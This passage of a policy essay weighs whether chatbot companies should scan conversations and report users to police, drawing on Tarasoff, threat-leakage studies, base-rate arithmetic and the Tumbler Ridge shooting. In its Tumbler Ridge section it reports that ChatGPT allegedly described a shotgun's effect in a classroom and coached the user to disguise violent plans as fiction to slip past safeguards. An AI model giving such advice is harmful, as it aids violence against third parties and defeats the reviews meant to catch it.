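A therapist usually meets a patient in person, has training in mental illness and has one caseload. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people, and its reviewers and the experts who advise them work from text. The Tarasoff majority could judge therapists by the ordinary skill of their profession, but no established profession sets a standard for people who review chatbot conversations.

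Mistakes may also do more harm at a company's scale. A therapist who warns too readily may wrong a few patients over a career, but a company with an equally cautious rule could send the police to thousands of homes. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told the New York Times that additional reports could overwhelm the police, who can do little with information that isn't timely, relevant and actionable. A referral to the police may also harm the user more than a warning to the victim would. The majority could accept needless warnings as reasonable partly because they left the patient free, but police who receive a referral may detain the user, as they briefly detained Poddar.

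The law protects a patient's confidences more strongly than a chatbot user's, yet a therapist must still sometimes disclose them. Supporters of referral can fairly say that a company has less legal reason to stay silent. But even without legal privilege, people who use a chatbot as a therapist may stop confiding in it for the same reasons Clark expected patients to stop confiding in their therapists.

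Courts could still decide that a company has a special relationship with its users. The Tarasoff majority observed that judges had tended to create new duties by adding to the list of such relationships, and in 2018 the California court added universities, which must protect students from foreseeable violence in class. A company that answers a user's questions for months is more closely connected to him than a passer-by is. That might justify some duty, but it would have to allow for how little the company's staff can learn from a transcript.

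### A duty to act and a duty to search

Tarasoff concerned what a therapist must do with something a patient has told him. In a footnote, the majority accepted that it would sometimes be unreasonable to require a therapist to question the patient or investigate independently to discover who the victim was. A federal appeals court required more in 1983, when it held that assessing a patient's dangerousness includes consulting his earlier records. But the clinicians in both cases already had a particular patient to assess, and neither ruling required anyone to screen the public for dangerous people.

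The Tarasoff reasoning supports a duty to act, which would require an AI company to respond when its reviewers concluded that a user was dangerous. It does not support a duty to search, which would require the company to scan everyone's conversations to find such users. Someone can accept the duty to act and still reject the duty to search.

In practice one can lead to the other. The majority's rule covers a therapist who should have recognised the danger. If courts applied it to AI companies, a victim's family could argue that better software would have identified the killer, and companies would scan more to protect themselves. Mosk's rule, which covers only dangers that someone recognised, would avoid that pressure but reward ignorance. Weinstock and colleagues found this flaw in the 2004 rulings. A therapist who dismissed a threat without assessing it apparently escaped liability, while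 one who took it seriously and chose hospital treatment over a warning could be sued. A company could avoid the duty under Mosk's rule by ending its scans or by encrypting conversations so it couldn't read them.

Marple wants lawmakers to require chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do. Zadig replies that companies forced to act for the police might become de facto government agents, which could turn their voluntary investigations into unconstitutional searches.

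### Acting without calling the police

A company that accepts a duty to protect does not always have to make a referral. Therapists can sometimes protect a victim better by putting a patient in hospital than by giving a warning, which Weinstock and colleagues note can inflame the situation. A chatbot can refuse to help with an attack and direct the user to crisis support, and the company can close the account or alert someone the user trusts. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief for Canadian ministers by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, cautions against putting police reporting first. It argues that this raises privacy and constitutional concerns and neglects how companies design their chatbots.

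These measures suit a user who is distressed, or who needs the chatbot's help to do harm. They do much less to stop someone who already has a gun, a target and a date. Closing that person's account does not take away the gun, and it ends the conversation in which the company might have noticed the danger growing. A sensible approach, following the Tarasoff majority's test of necessity, is for the company to use a less intrusive measure if that would protect the victim, and to tell the police if it would not.

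### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

The arguments so far concern threats to one person or a few dozen. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technology that would let one person kill millions. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed those materials from the world, and the threat of punishment would not have stopped everyone.

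His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems;
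- people's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom argues that if a weapon like the easy nuclear bomb appeared, states would need to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing to use it. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would classify what each wearer was doing and pass suspicious activity to an officer, who could send the police. This process resembles OpenAI's, but it would cover everything people do. States might have to build the system in advance, because they could have only hours or days of warning. He concedes that a system on standby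 would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", which a bad government could switch on.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If the hypothesis is true, it gives a reason for more surveillance, but other considerations may outweigh that reason. He does not judge whether they do, or conclude that states should build the surveillance system he describes.

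Critics dispute the premises of Bostrom's argument. The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe and that we may not have to assume technology will keep advancing. But Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million of the population, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual". At one in a million, they would include about 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users, if those users were typical of humanity. The objection about continued progress is harder for him to answer, because societies that could block a dangerous technology would have less need to monitor everyone.

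A shooting that kills eight people is far too small to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, so his argument does not directly support scanning for ordinary violence. It applies more to users trying to make a pandemic pathogen. Even for that threat, he suggests starting with targeted measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA. Monitoring AI conversations for attempts to build biological weapons would fit that approach better than searching them for every kind of threat.

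Monitoring could not provide the near-certain prevention that his worst cases require, because dangerous users can go elsewhere. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, points out that people can gather knowledge through encrypted apps or open-source models on their own computers, where they are hard to observe. This objection is weaker for ordinary violence, since monitoring that catches only careless attackers could still save lives. Some attackers are careless about chatbots even when they are careful elsewhere. Before a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025, he asked ChatGPT which phones he could activate without giving personal information. This was months before OpenAI disclosed that it reports users to the police, and later attackers may be warier.

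## How well stated intent predicts violence

A company deciding whether to call the police about a user needs to know what share of people who make similar statements go on to attack. Supporters of referring users to the police tend to think of attackers who announced their plans, while critics think of people who said something alarming and then did nothing. Researchers have studied attackers far more thoroughly than people who made such statements and never acted on them, so most of the familiar percentages don't show how likely a particular user is to attack.

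### What attackers said beforehand

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who committed public mass shootings that killed at least four people in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Coders searched diaries, manifestos, court transcripts, police records and news coverage for leakage, meaning that the attacker had told a third party he intended to do harm. They found it in 79 cases (46.5%). The attacker had threatened a shooting in 35 of those, about a fifth of all 170 cases, and violence in more general terms in the other 44.

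Technology companies could not have seen most of these leaks. Of the 79 attackers who leaked their plans, 52 did so in person and only ten online. They most often told a co-worker or boss, or a wife or girlfriend. Young attackers were much more likely to leak: 18 of the 21 who were 20 or younger had done so, as had 12 of the 13 who attacked a school below college level. The data end in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 91 silent attackers would have confided in a chatbot.

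The FBI had better records for a smaller group. In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) used police investigative files on 63 people who opened fire in public places between 2000 and 2013, and found leakage in 56% of cases. They chose the 63 from a list of 160 because the files held enough background, and these attacks killed more people on average than the ones they left out.

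Forty of the 63 attackers had a particular person or group in mind, and 22 of the 40 had threatened or confronted their target beforehand. Nearly all did so in person, and only three used writing or electronic messages. Silver and colleagues note that a written threat tends to bring police and extra security, which an attacker wants to avoid. An attacker who believed his chatbot conversations were private might therefore write things there that he would not send to his target. Once he learned that the company reports users, he would have the same reason to avoid writing them to the chatbot.

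The FBI study also found that none of the people who noticed leakage had reported it to the police, which helps the case for referral. Silver and colleagues suggest that these people may have feared overreacting. A company's reviewer also doesn't have the loyalties that friends and relatives have, so the reviewer might report a statement that they would keep to themselves.

The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 that each injured or killed at least three people, carried out by 180 attackers. Three-quarters of the attackers had behaved or communicated in ways that worried others, and 23% had made worrying statements online. The three-quarters figure is higher than the leakage figures partly because it also counts behaviour such as angry outbursts, stalking and delusional behaviour. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a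 systematic review of warning signs before such killings, separates "leakage", a communication about a planned offence, from "leaking", which also covers preparations and an interest in earlier offences. The wider definition includes more attackers, but also more people who never attack anyone.

Few of the attackers who had threatened their eventual targets had said where or when they would strike. The Secret Service therefore advises communities not to wait for a direct and specific threat. A company that required a name, a place and a date before reporting a user would miss most of these attackers, which supports OpenAI's decision to apply its threshold flexibly. But the Secret Service also says that most people who behave similarly never commit such an attack, so a company that relaxed its threshold would report more people who would never attack.

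Some leakage comes too late to help. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the gunman who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 revealed his intent online only about a minute before he went in. Attackers usually start planning much earlier. Of the 34 attackers whose planning time Silver and colleagues could establish, 26 had planned for a week or more. A company may therefore have time to notice a plan, though the attacker may say nothing for most of that time to show that the danger is imminent.

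### Why the percentages do not work in reverse

Peterson and colleagues estimated how likely an attacker was to have leaked, which can be very different from what the company needs to know: how likely someone who makes a threat is to attack. Suppose 79 other people had said the same things as the 79 shooters who leaked, but had not attacked. Half of those who made such threats would then have attacked. If 79 million others had said the same things without attacking, the share would be about one in a million. Peterson and colleagues would have reported 46.5% in both cases, because they examined only people who had attacked.

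Silver and colleagues call their study purely descriptive and warn readers not to treat the behaviours as predictors, because they compared only mental health and suicidal behaviour with the general population. They suggest that later researchers compare attackers with people whose plots were disrupted, and with people who alarmed others but never intended an attack. The first comparison would show whether attackers who succeed are unusually secretive. Only the second would help a company estimate how many of the people it flags are harmless.

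Hindsight also distorts the record. After a massacre, investigators interview people who knew the attacker, and a remark that a colleague had dismissed becomes evidence of leakage. Nobody conducts similar interviews about a man who made the same remark but never attacked anyone. The record can also miss leakage, since Peterson and colleagues relied on public sources and some attackers may have told people who never came forward.

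### What happens after a threat

To estimate what a company needs to know, how likely a person who threatens violence is to commit it, researchers have to follow people who have made threats. The largest such studies come from American schools. In a school threat assessment, a team of educators, support staff and administrators looks into a student's threat, judges how serious it is and decides what to do. Dewey Cornell, a professor at the University of Virginia, developed widely used guidelines for these teams and has co-written much of the research on them, so he is partly evaluating his own method.

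Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025), in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, examined 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools. An attack followed in 1,533 cases (10.9%), and 38 cases, about one in 370 of all those examined, involved a serious injury. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, describes a study of 166 schools in five states with similar results. Students attempted violence in 234 cases, or about 10%. Others stopped 57 of these attempts, and the students carried out 177. Of those carried out, 102 injured nobody, 68 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. According to the NCJA, an American criminal justice association, a review of more than 23,000 Florida assessments from the 2021–22 school year found that students carried out about 6% of threats.

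The teams' judgments help predict which threats will lead to an attempted attack. The guidelines separate transient threats, such as a passing burst of anger, from substantive ones, where the student seems to mean it. In two large studies that CNA cites, students attempted an attack in about 30% of the cases that teams had rated very serious, about three times the average rate. The people making these ratings knew the student and could question him and his parents.

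These rates may understate how many of the students would have attacked if left alone, because the schools intervened. They also overstate the risk of deadly violence, because most of the attacks were fights or assaults that caused no serious injury. The serious-injury rate of roughly 0.3% is a closer comparison for a company worried about killings, but it is still likely to be well above the rate at which students who make threats kill.

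Adults who threaten people they know can be far more dangerous. In *Threats to kill*, Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007) traced 613 people convicted in Victoria, Australia, of threatening to kill someone in 1993 or 1994. Within ten years, 44% were convicted of a further violent offence. Nineteen (3%) committed a homicide, and another eight were convicted of attempted murder. The homicide rate was more than 100 times what would be expected by chance. Five of those killed were the people the offender had originally threatened.

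Warren and colleagues presented these results as a challenge to the view that threats don't predict violence, which Silver and colleagues repeat, citing several studies. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because much of the sceptical research concerns threats to public figures, which usually come from strangers. In Victoria, offenders had mostly threatened partners, relatives, acquaintances or co-workers, and only about 6% had threatened a stranger. So a reviewer would have some reason to worry more about a user who wants to kill his former wife than about one who wants to kill a senator.

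The Victorian figures would still overstate the danger from a typical chatbot user. The study included only threats that frightened the victim and led to a report, a charge and a conviction. A man who has told only ChatGPT that he wants to kill his manager meets none of these conditions. For 60% of the offenders in the study, the threat was a minor part of more serious offending. Among offenders convicted mainly or only of the threat and not imprisoned, the share later convicted of violence fell to 33%. The 44% figure also covers any violent conviction over ten years, while OpenAI's threshold concerns imminent harm.

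Some threats are neither jokes nor plans. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* describes 77 adolescents whom doctors had referred for psychiatric evaluation because they had threatened a school massacre. Only three were joking, but 46 had made no preparations. The files showed a clear intention in only 14 of the 77 cases and "passive thinking" in 56. Doctors probably did not refer the most obvious jokers, so jokes are likely to be more common among threats in general. A reviewer who asks only whether a message is fiction or a plan could not classify most of these teenagers' threats.

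### How common violent thoughts and threats are

Warren and colleagues cite crime surveys in which between 1.5% and 2% of people said someone had threatened them in a frightening way in the previous year. The global murder rate in 2022 was 6.1 per 100,000 people, according to *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a medical case report. These figures suggest that roughly 250 to 330 people receive a frightening threat for every person who is murdered. The comparison is crude because the surveys and the murder rate cover different countries and years, and many murderers give no warning.

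Private thoughts are harder to count than threats, and reliable figures for the general population are hard to find. The same case report cites an analysis that found homicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of killing someone, in 0.25% of a national sample from American emergency departments. Emergency patients are not typical of the public, and doctors can record only the thoughts they learn about. If 0.25% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users typed such thoughts, that would be two million people, nearly all of whom would never kill anyone.

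### Whether software can recognise intent

A system that flags threats has to work out what a user means and then predict whether he will do it. Better language models should help a good deal with interpreting messages. They may help less with prediction, because an angry user may not yet know what he will do, and in that case even a perfect understanding of his messages would not reveal it.

No known controlled test from 2025 or 2026 measures how well classifiers or language models separate real intent from fiction, jokes and venting. The closest is a small check in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which labelled what users and chatbots said in troubling conversations. The paper checked its label for users' violent thoughts on 20 messages. The label was correctly applied to all eight messages that contained such thoughts and wrongly applied to two of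 the other twelve.

The same study had a second label, for replies in which the chatbot validated a user's violent feelings. The labeller had instructions to exclude fiction, video games, role-play and metaphor, but seven of the ten messages it marked were mistakes. Instructions to ignore fiction evidently don't guarantee a precise label, though ten messages are too few to conclude much from about the technology.

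Neither check tracked whether anyone later became violent, and both used far too few messages to show whether a detector would work on a whole population. By a statistical rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless conversation in a thousand, a tester must run it on about 3,000 harmless conversations without it flagging any. AI companies have enough conversations for such a test. They could test how well a detector distinguishes threats from jokes and stories by asking volunteers to write and label examples of each. Testing how well it predicts violence would require following real users for months or years, which would itself be intrusive.

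Researchers who predict violence in prisons and hospitals have more information than a transcript provides, but their results are still uncertain. A 2012 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples, totalling 24,827 people, to estimate how accurately risk assessment tools predict violence and antisocial behaviour. Pistone (2012), in *A Critical Review of Research Methods*, criticised the review and argued that psychologists would predict violence better if they also considered personality traits. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), a later review from Fazel's group, examined tools for people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals, where staff use them routinely. The group undertook it because the extent and quality of the evidence for the tools' predictions remained uncertain.

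### How rarity affects accuracy

The positive predictive value of a system is the share of the people it flags who really would have attacked. It depends on three numbers:

- *s*, the share of attackers that the system flags;
- *f*, the share of harmless people that it flags by mistake;
- *b*, the base rate, which is the share of attackers in the whole population.

The formula is:

positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

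The numerator counts the attackers the system flags, and the denominator adds the harmless people it flags. When attackers are very rare, even a small *f* applies to so many harmless people that those flagged far outnumber the flagged attackers.

Warren and colleagues' study shows how much the reliability of a violence prediction depends on the base rate. Its statistical model used mental disorder, substance abuse, a young age at first conviction and, surprisingly, a lack of earlier convictions. The model identified 67% of the offenders who became violent again and wrongly flagged 29% of those who did not. Because 44% of the group became violent, 64% of the people it flagged were correctly identified. With the same error rates in a group where only 1% would become violent, that share would fall to about 2%.

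For a chatbot company the base rate is lower still. The following example uses invented numbers and is not an estimate of any real system. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 100 will attack someone and say so in their conversations. The company checks conversations in three stages:

1. A detector flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of the harmless users.
2. Reviewers pass on 80% of the attackers they see and 1% of the harmless users.
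3. Investigators refer 80% of the remaining attackers to the police, and 2% of the remaining harmless users.

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| After the detector | 90 | About 1 million | 0.009% |
| After the reviewers | 72 | About 10,000 | 0.7% |
| After the investigators | About 58 | About 200 | 22% |

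The company refers about 258 people to the police, and 22% of them would have attacked. It misses 42 of the 100 attackers, as well as every attacker who never mentioned the plan to the chatbot. Employees also open the conversations of about a million harmless users.

In this example, the detector is 900 times as likely to flag an attacker as a harmless user. Reviewers are 80 times as likely to pass on an attacker, and investigators 40 times. Together, the three stages are 2.88 million times as likely to refer an attacker as a harmless user. Even so, most of the people referred are harmless, because harmless users outnumber attackers by ten million to one.

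The company would gain more from reducing false alarms than from catching more attackers. Flagging all 100 attackers would raise the final figure only from 22% to 24%, while halving the number of false flags would raise it to 37%. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users would lower the figure to about 3% and leave reviewers with ten million conversations to read.

### Mistakes that all three stages share

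The example assumes that the stages make their mistakes independently, but a harmless conversation that the detector wrongly flags is probably more likely than other harmless conversations to mislead a reviewer. A novelist might draft a murderer's confession in the first person, in plain language, with real street names. The detector would mistake it for a plan because nothing in the text marks it as fiction. The reviewer, reading the same text, might make the same mistake, and so might the investigator.

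A reviewer who would forward 1% of harmless conversations chosen at random may therefore forward far more than 1% of the harmless ones that the software has already flagged. If investigators referred 10% of the harmless people whose cases reached them, instead of 2%, the number of harmless people reported to the police would rise from 200 to 1,000, and the positive predictive value would fall from 22% to about 5%.

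Shared judgments also help the system catch attackers, since a person is likely to notice a threat blunt enough for the software to notice. But reviewers and investigators each recognise only 80% of attackers, so correct referrals could rise from 58 to 80 at most, while mistaken referrals could rise from 200 towards one million, the number of people the detector wrongly flagged. Correlated errors therefore tend to make the share of referrals that are correct lower than simple multiplication suggests.

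To avoid repeating earlier mistakes, investigators need evidence that was not available at earlier stages. A record showing that the user bought a gun last week is much more informative than a third reading of the same conversation. Police have access to records that a company does not, which is a reason to involve them in doubtful cases, but they can check them only after the company has named the user.

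### When the probability is high enough

Whether a 22% chance justifies a referral depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the user would attack, *B* the benefit of a right referral and *C* the harm of a wrong one, measured on the same scale. A referral brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The company should refer the user when the benefit is larger, which simplifies to:

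refer when *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a correct referral does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the company should refer only users who are more likely than not to attack. If the good is nine times the harm, a probability above 10% is enough.

If 22% of referrals are right, referral is worthwhile when the benefit of a right one is more than about three and a half times the harm of a wrong one. Most people would probably accept that ratio when the benefit is a life saved and the harm is a distressing visit from the police. The company shouldn't send the police everything the detector flags, because in this example the benefit would then have to be about 11,000 times the harm. After human review, the ratio falls to about 140.

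The benefit, however, depends on whether the police prevent the attack. In the Tarasoff case, they failed to prevent the killing. If the police prevented only half the attacks that a company correctly reported, referral would be justified only if preventing an attack did about seven times as much good as a wrong referral did harm. With the correlated errors above, where the police receive reports about roughly 1,000 harmless people, it would have to do about 35 times as much good. Referral might still be justified if the attack would have been a massacre and a wrong referral meant a short conversation at the door. It would be much harder to justify if wrong referrals often led to detention, a criminal charge or the loss of a job.

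The rule also requires the probability for the particular user, whereas 22% is an average over 258 people. A user who has named a victim, bought a gun and chosen a date might have an 80% probability of violence, and one who has written a vague threat might have 2%. Referring both because the average looked acceptable would be unfair to the second user. To learn which features distinguish them, a company would have to find out what happened after earlier referrals, and OpenAI has published no outcomes.

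The formula also compares referral only with doing nothing, although the company could use a milder measure such as closing the account. If closing the account would prevent most of the harm, *B* should include only the extra protection that the police would add, and the company should require a higher probability before calling them.

Finally, the formula applies only once the company knows about a worrying conversation. It leaves out the harm done by searching for one, *S*, which includes the harm to the million harmless users whose conversations employees opened and to the people who stopped speaking freely. In the invented example, the whole system is worth running only if 58 × *B* is greater than 200 × *C* + *S*. A large enough *S* would therefore justify rejecting a duty to search for worrying conversations while still accepting a duty to act on those the company already knows about.

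### Harmless users who made real threats

The definition of a false positive covers both the novelist and a man who seriously threatened his former manager, frightened himself and would have calmed down by morning. Many people would not call it a mistake to report the man, since the company had good grounds for concern and a visit might help him.

Evidence suggests that people who make threats often need help themselves. Sixteen of the 613 offenders in Warren and colleagues' study killed themselves within ten years. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had been suicidal beforehand, or who had received counselling, were more likely than others to have leaked their plans, and concluded that leakage may often be a cry for help. But they also warned that criminal charges could make such a person's crisis worse, so calling the police may not get that person the help they need.

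Schools can act on weak evidence because many of their responses are mild. The Secret Service intends threat assessment to identify people who may pose a risk and steer them away from violence, not to predict who will become violent. A student who was never going to attack may still benefit from counselling. In the Florida review, 90% of students stayed at their original school. But the response can be harsh. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, reported on assessments in Virginia in which schools suspended 43% of the students, though none of the threats led to serious physical harm.

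Counting everyone who was distressed or angry as a correct referral would make almost any system look accurate, since most people who write about killing are distressed or angry. A company that wanted an accurate measure would keep the strict definition of a false positive and separately record how many of the people wrongly referred received help they wanted. In the formula, such help lowers *C* for that person, while an arrest raises it, even if the police acted reasonably on what the company told them.

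The law sometimes treats a threat as a harm in itself, which is another reason not to count every such referral as an error. That reason is weaker when the man has told only a chatbot, because his former manager has not been frightened. She would first hear of the threat from the company or the police, and telling her would be worth the fear it caused only if he might really have attacked her.

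## Attacks by users who were not reported

OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before she killed anyone, and employees read what she had written. They closed her account without calling the police. Because the software had flagged her, the argument about this case is mostly over how the company responded.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Jesse Van Rootselaar was 17 in June 2025 and lived in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Lawyers for one of the victims say OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning".

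About a dozen employees reviewed the account. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), some of them recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the leaders thought the case did not pose a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. For teenage users, OpenAI also had few options then between banning the account and calling the police, because it did not introduce its alerts to parents until that autumn.

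The two sides dispute who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints by people who were at the school during the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat "against real people" and wanted to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town. They also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overrode the investigators, and that chief executive Sam Altman approved the result. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the lawyers believe but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part and said the investigators report to Kwon himself.

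The remedy depends on why OpenAI made no referral. If its staff applied the company's rule faithfully, a looser rule would have led to a referral. If executives overrode the investigators to protect the company's image, they could have overridden a looser rule too, and outside oversight would matter more than the rule's wording. Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, takes the second view of the industry in general. He told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the people who make money from them.

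### From the ban to the shooting

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed it.

She also confided in a person. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged James Bryant, a 30-year-old in Washington state, with conspiracy to murder. They allege that she and Bryant discussed preparations in private messages on Discord, a chat service, from November 2025 until the day of the attack. In January she asked whether he would report her if she attacked her old high school instead of a mall, and he reportedly promised to tell nobody. Prosecutors say he later tried to talk her out of it, but also that he sent money and agreed to broadcast the shooting. If they are right, she stated her plan most clearly to someone who did not intend to report it.

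On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, killed five pupils and an education assistant, and then killed herself. Hospitals and medics treated 27 people for injuries.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the attack, as a police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). It discovered the second account after the shooter's name became public, and reported it to the police as well. In April, Altman apologised to the town in a statement, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

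### What the police already knew

The RCMP already knew, without a report from OpenAI, that Van Rootselaar was in trouble. Officers had responded to several mental health calls about her, and doctors had held her in hospital more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. Police last visited the home in the spring of 2025, at most a few months before OpenAI banned her.

Police also knew about guns in the house, having seized them on a visit within the two years before the attack. The lawful owner successfully petitioned to get them back, and a relative told the Globe and Mail that the police returned them about a month before the shooting.

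It is unclear whether she used one of those guns. In February an RCMP commander said police had never seized the main weapon used at the school, but the FBI's complaint against Bryant suggests otherwise. According to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026), Bryant told officers that she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family safe and hidden them in her room. One of the weapons in the complaint is an SKS, a semi-automatic rifle that the RCMP had once seized.

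### What has emerged about the chats

In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it said were conversations between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT, without disclosing how it got them. In that account, the chatbot vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. It also advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026). A line attributed to the chatbot, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it," opens *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), a reprint of the article.

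If the chats are genuine, ChatGPT advised a future killer how to pass as a novelist, which makes it harder for reviewers to tell dangerous users from the novelists they try not to report. Reviewers could give less weight to fictional framing, but they would then report more real novelists. Training the chatbot not to give such advice would avoid those extra reports.

The chats also matter to the question of blame, but the public record on that question is thin. Blame depends on what employees could see in June 2025, which may not match what a journalist obtained a year later. OpenAI's lawyers are trying to keep thousands of the user's messages sealed.

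### How OpenAI's threshold changed

When OpenAI's leaders decided against a referral, the company had not yet told the public that it made referrals. It first published its standard for them two months later, on 26 August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Sixteen days after the shooting, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described a revised standard in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI published a third version in a notice on 28 April 2026.

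| Date | Standard | What OpenAI does when a case meets it | Target, means and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "may refer" it to the police | No mention |
| February 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk" | The case merits a referral | The user may not have discussed them |
| April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | "we notify law enforcement" | The user may not have discussed them explicitly |

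O'Leary described the June 2025 decision in different words again, writing that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" at that time. A reviewer can point to planning in a transcript, such as a list of weapons or a question about when a school opens, whereas risk is a judgement about the person that a reviewer can reach without finding a plan. The change from planning to risk is probably the most important one, together with the statement that a user need not mention the target, the means or the timing.

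OpenAI also changed "may refer" to "we notify". The earlier wording let it choose not to refer a case that met the standard, while the new wording describes what it does every time. The April notice drops the words "serious physical", although the rest of the document is about violence and OpenAI may not have meant to widen the rule to lesser harms.

All three versions keep the word "imminent", which no longer fits easily with what OpenAI says it would refer. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so the danger in June 2025 was not imminent in the ordinary sense, and the leaders who said so were right on that point. Yet O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. Either the company now uses "imminent" loosely, or it would judge the danger to be closer than it turned out to be. When the user is American, a loose reading also carries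 a legal risk, because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers only dangers that require disclosure without delay.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI made some of the changes before the shooting, having brought in mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. A company that loosens its threshold can also apply the new one to accounts it has already banned. Had OpenAI done so in the autumn of 2025, it might have referred this account in time. According to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, Solomon made a similar request in March 2026, asking the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP.

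### Whether a referral would have prevented the attack

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account amounts to an admission that its old rule fell short. It is weak evidence that the new rule works, because the people who made that judgement knew what she had gone on to do. A fairer test would give reviewers her conversations from June 2025 mixed with others from the same month, without telling them which user had gone on to kill. They would probably pick out her account under the looser criteria, but the number of other accounts they picked out would be the more useful result.

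A referral does not stop an attack by itself. The RCMP would have received a report with no date for an attack and perhaps no target, about a teenager they had already visited. They might have spoken to her and left, much as the campus police in Berkeley did with Poddar in 1969, or taken her to hospital, which had happened before without lasting effect.

A report from OpenAI could more plausibly have prevented the attack by persuading the police not to return the guns. If the relative's account is right, they returned them around January 2026, about seven months after the ban. Evidence that someone in the house had spent several days describing shootings to a chatbot would have been a strong reason to refuse. Officials deciding whether to return a gun need to believe only that the household is unsafe, not that an attack is imminent. But a refusal could have prevented the attack only if she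 used a gun that the police had returned, which the RCMP's February statement and the FBI's complaint leave in doubt. OpenAI's report would also have had to reach whoever handled the petition.

If OpenAI had linked the second account to the first, its staff would have known that a user banned over gun violence had returned, and they might have seen messages written closer to the attack. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, which would help even if the referral threshold stayed the same. But a company can only recognise returning users reliably by collecting more identifying information from all its users.

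OpenAI had already flagged the conversation and its employees had debated it, so the case is much stronger evidence for a duty to act on reviewers' findings than for wider scanning.

### The Florida State University shooting

Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, is accused of killing two people in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Futurism reports that he had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting, how to turn off his weapon's safety and what ammunition to use.

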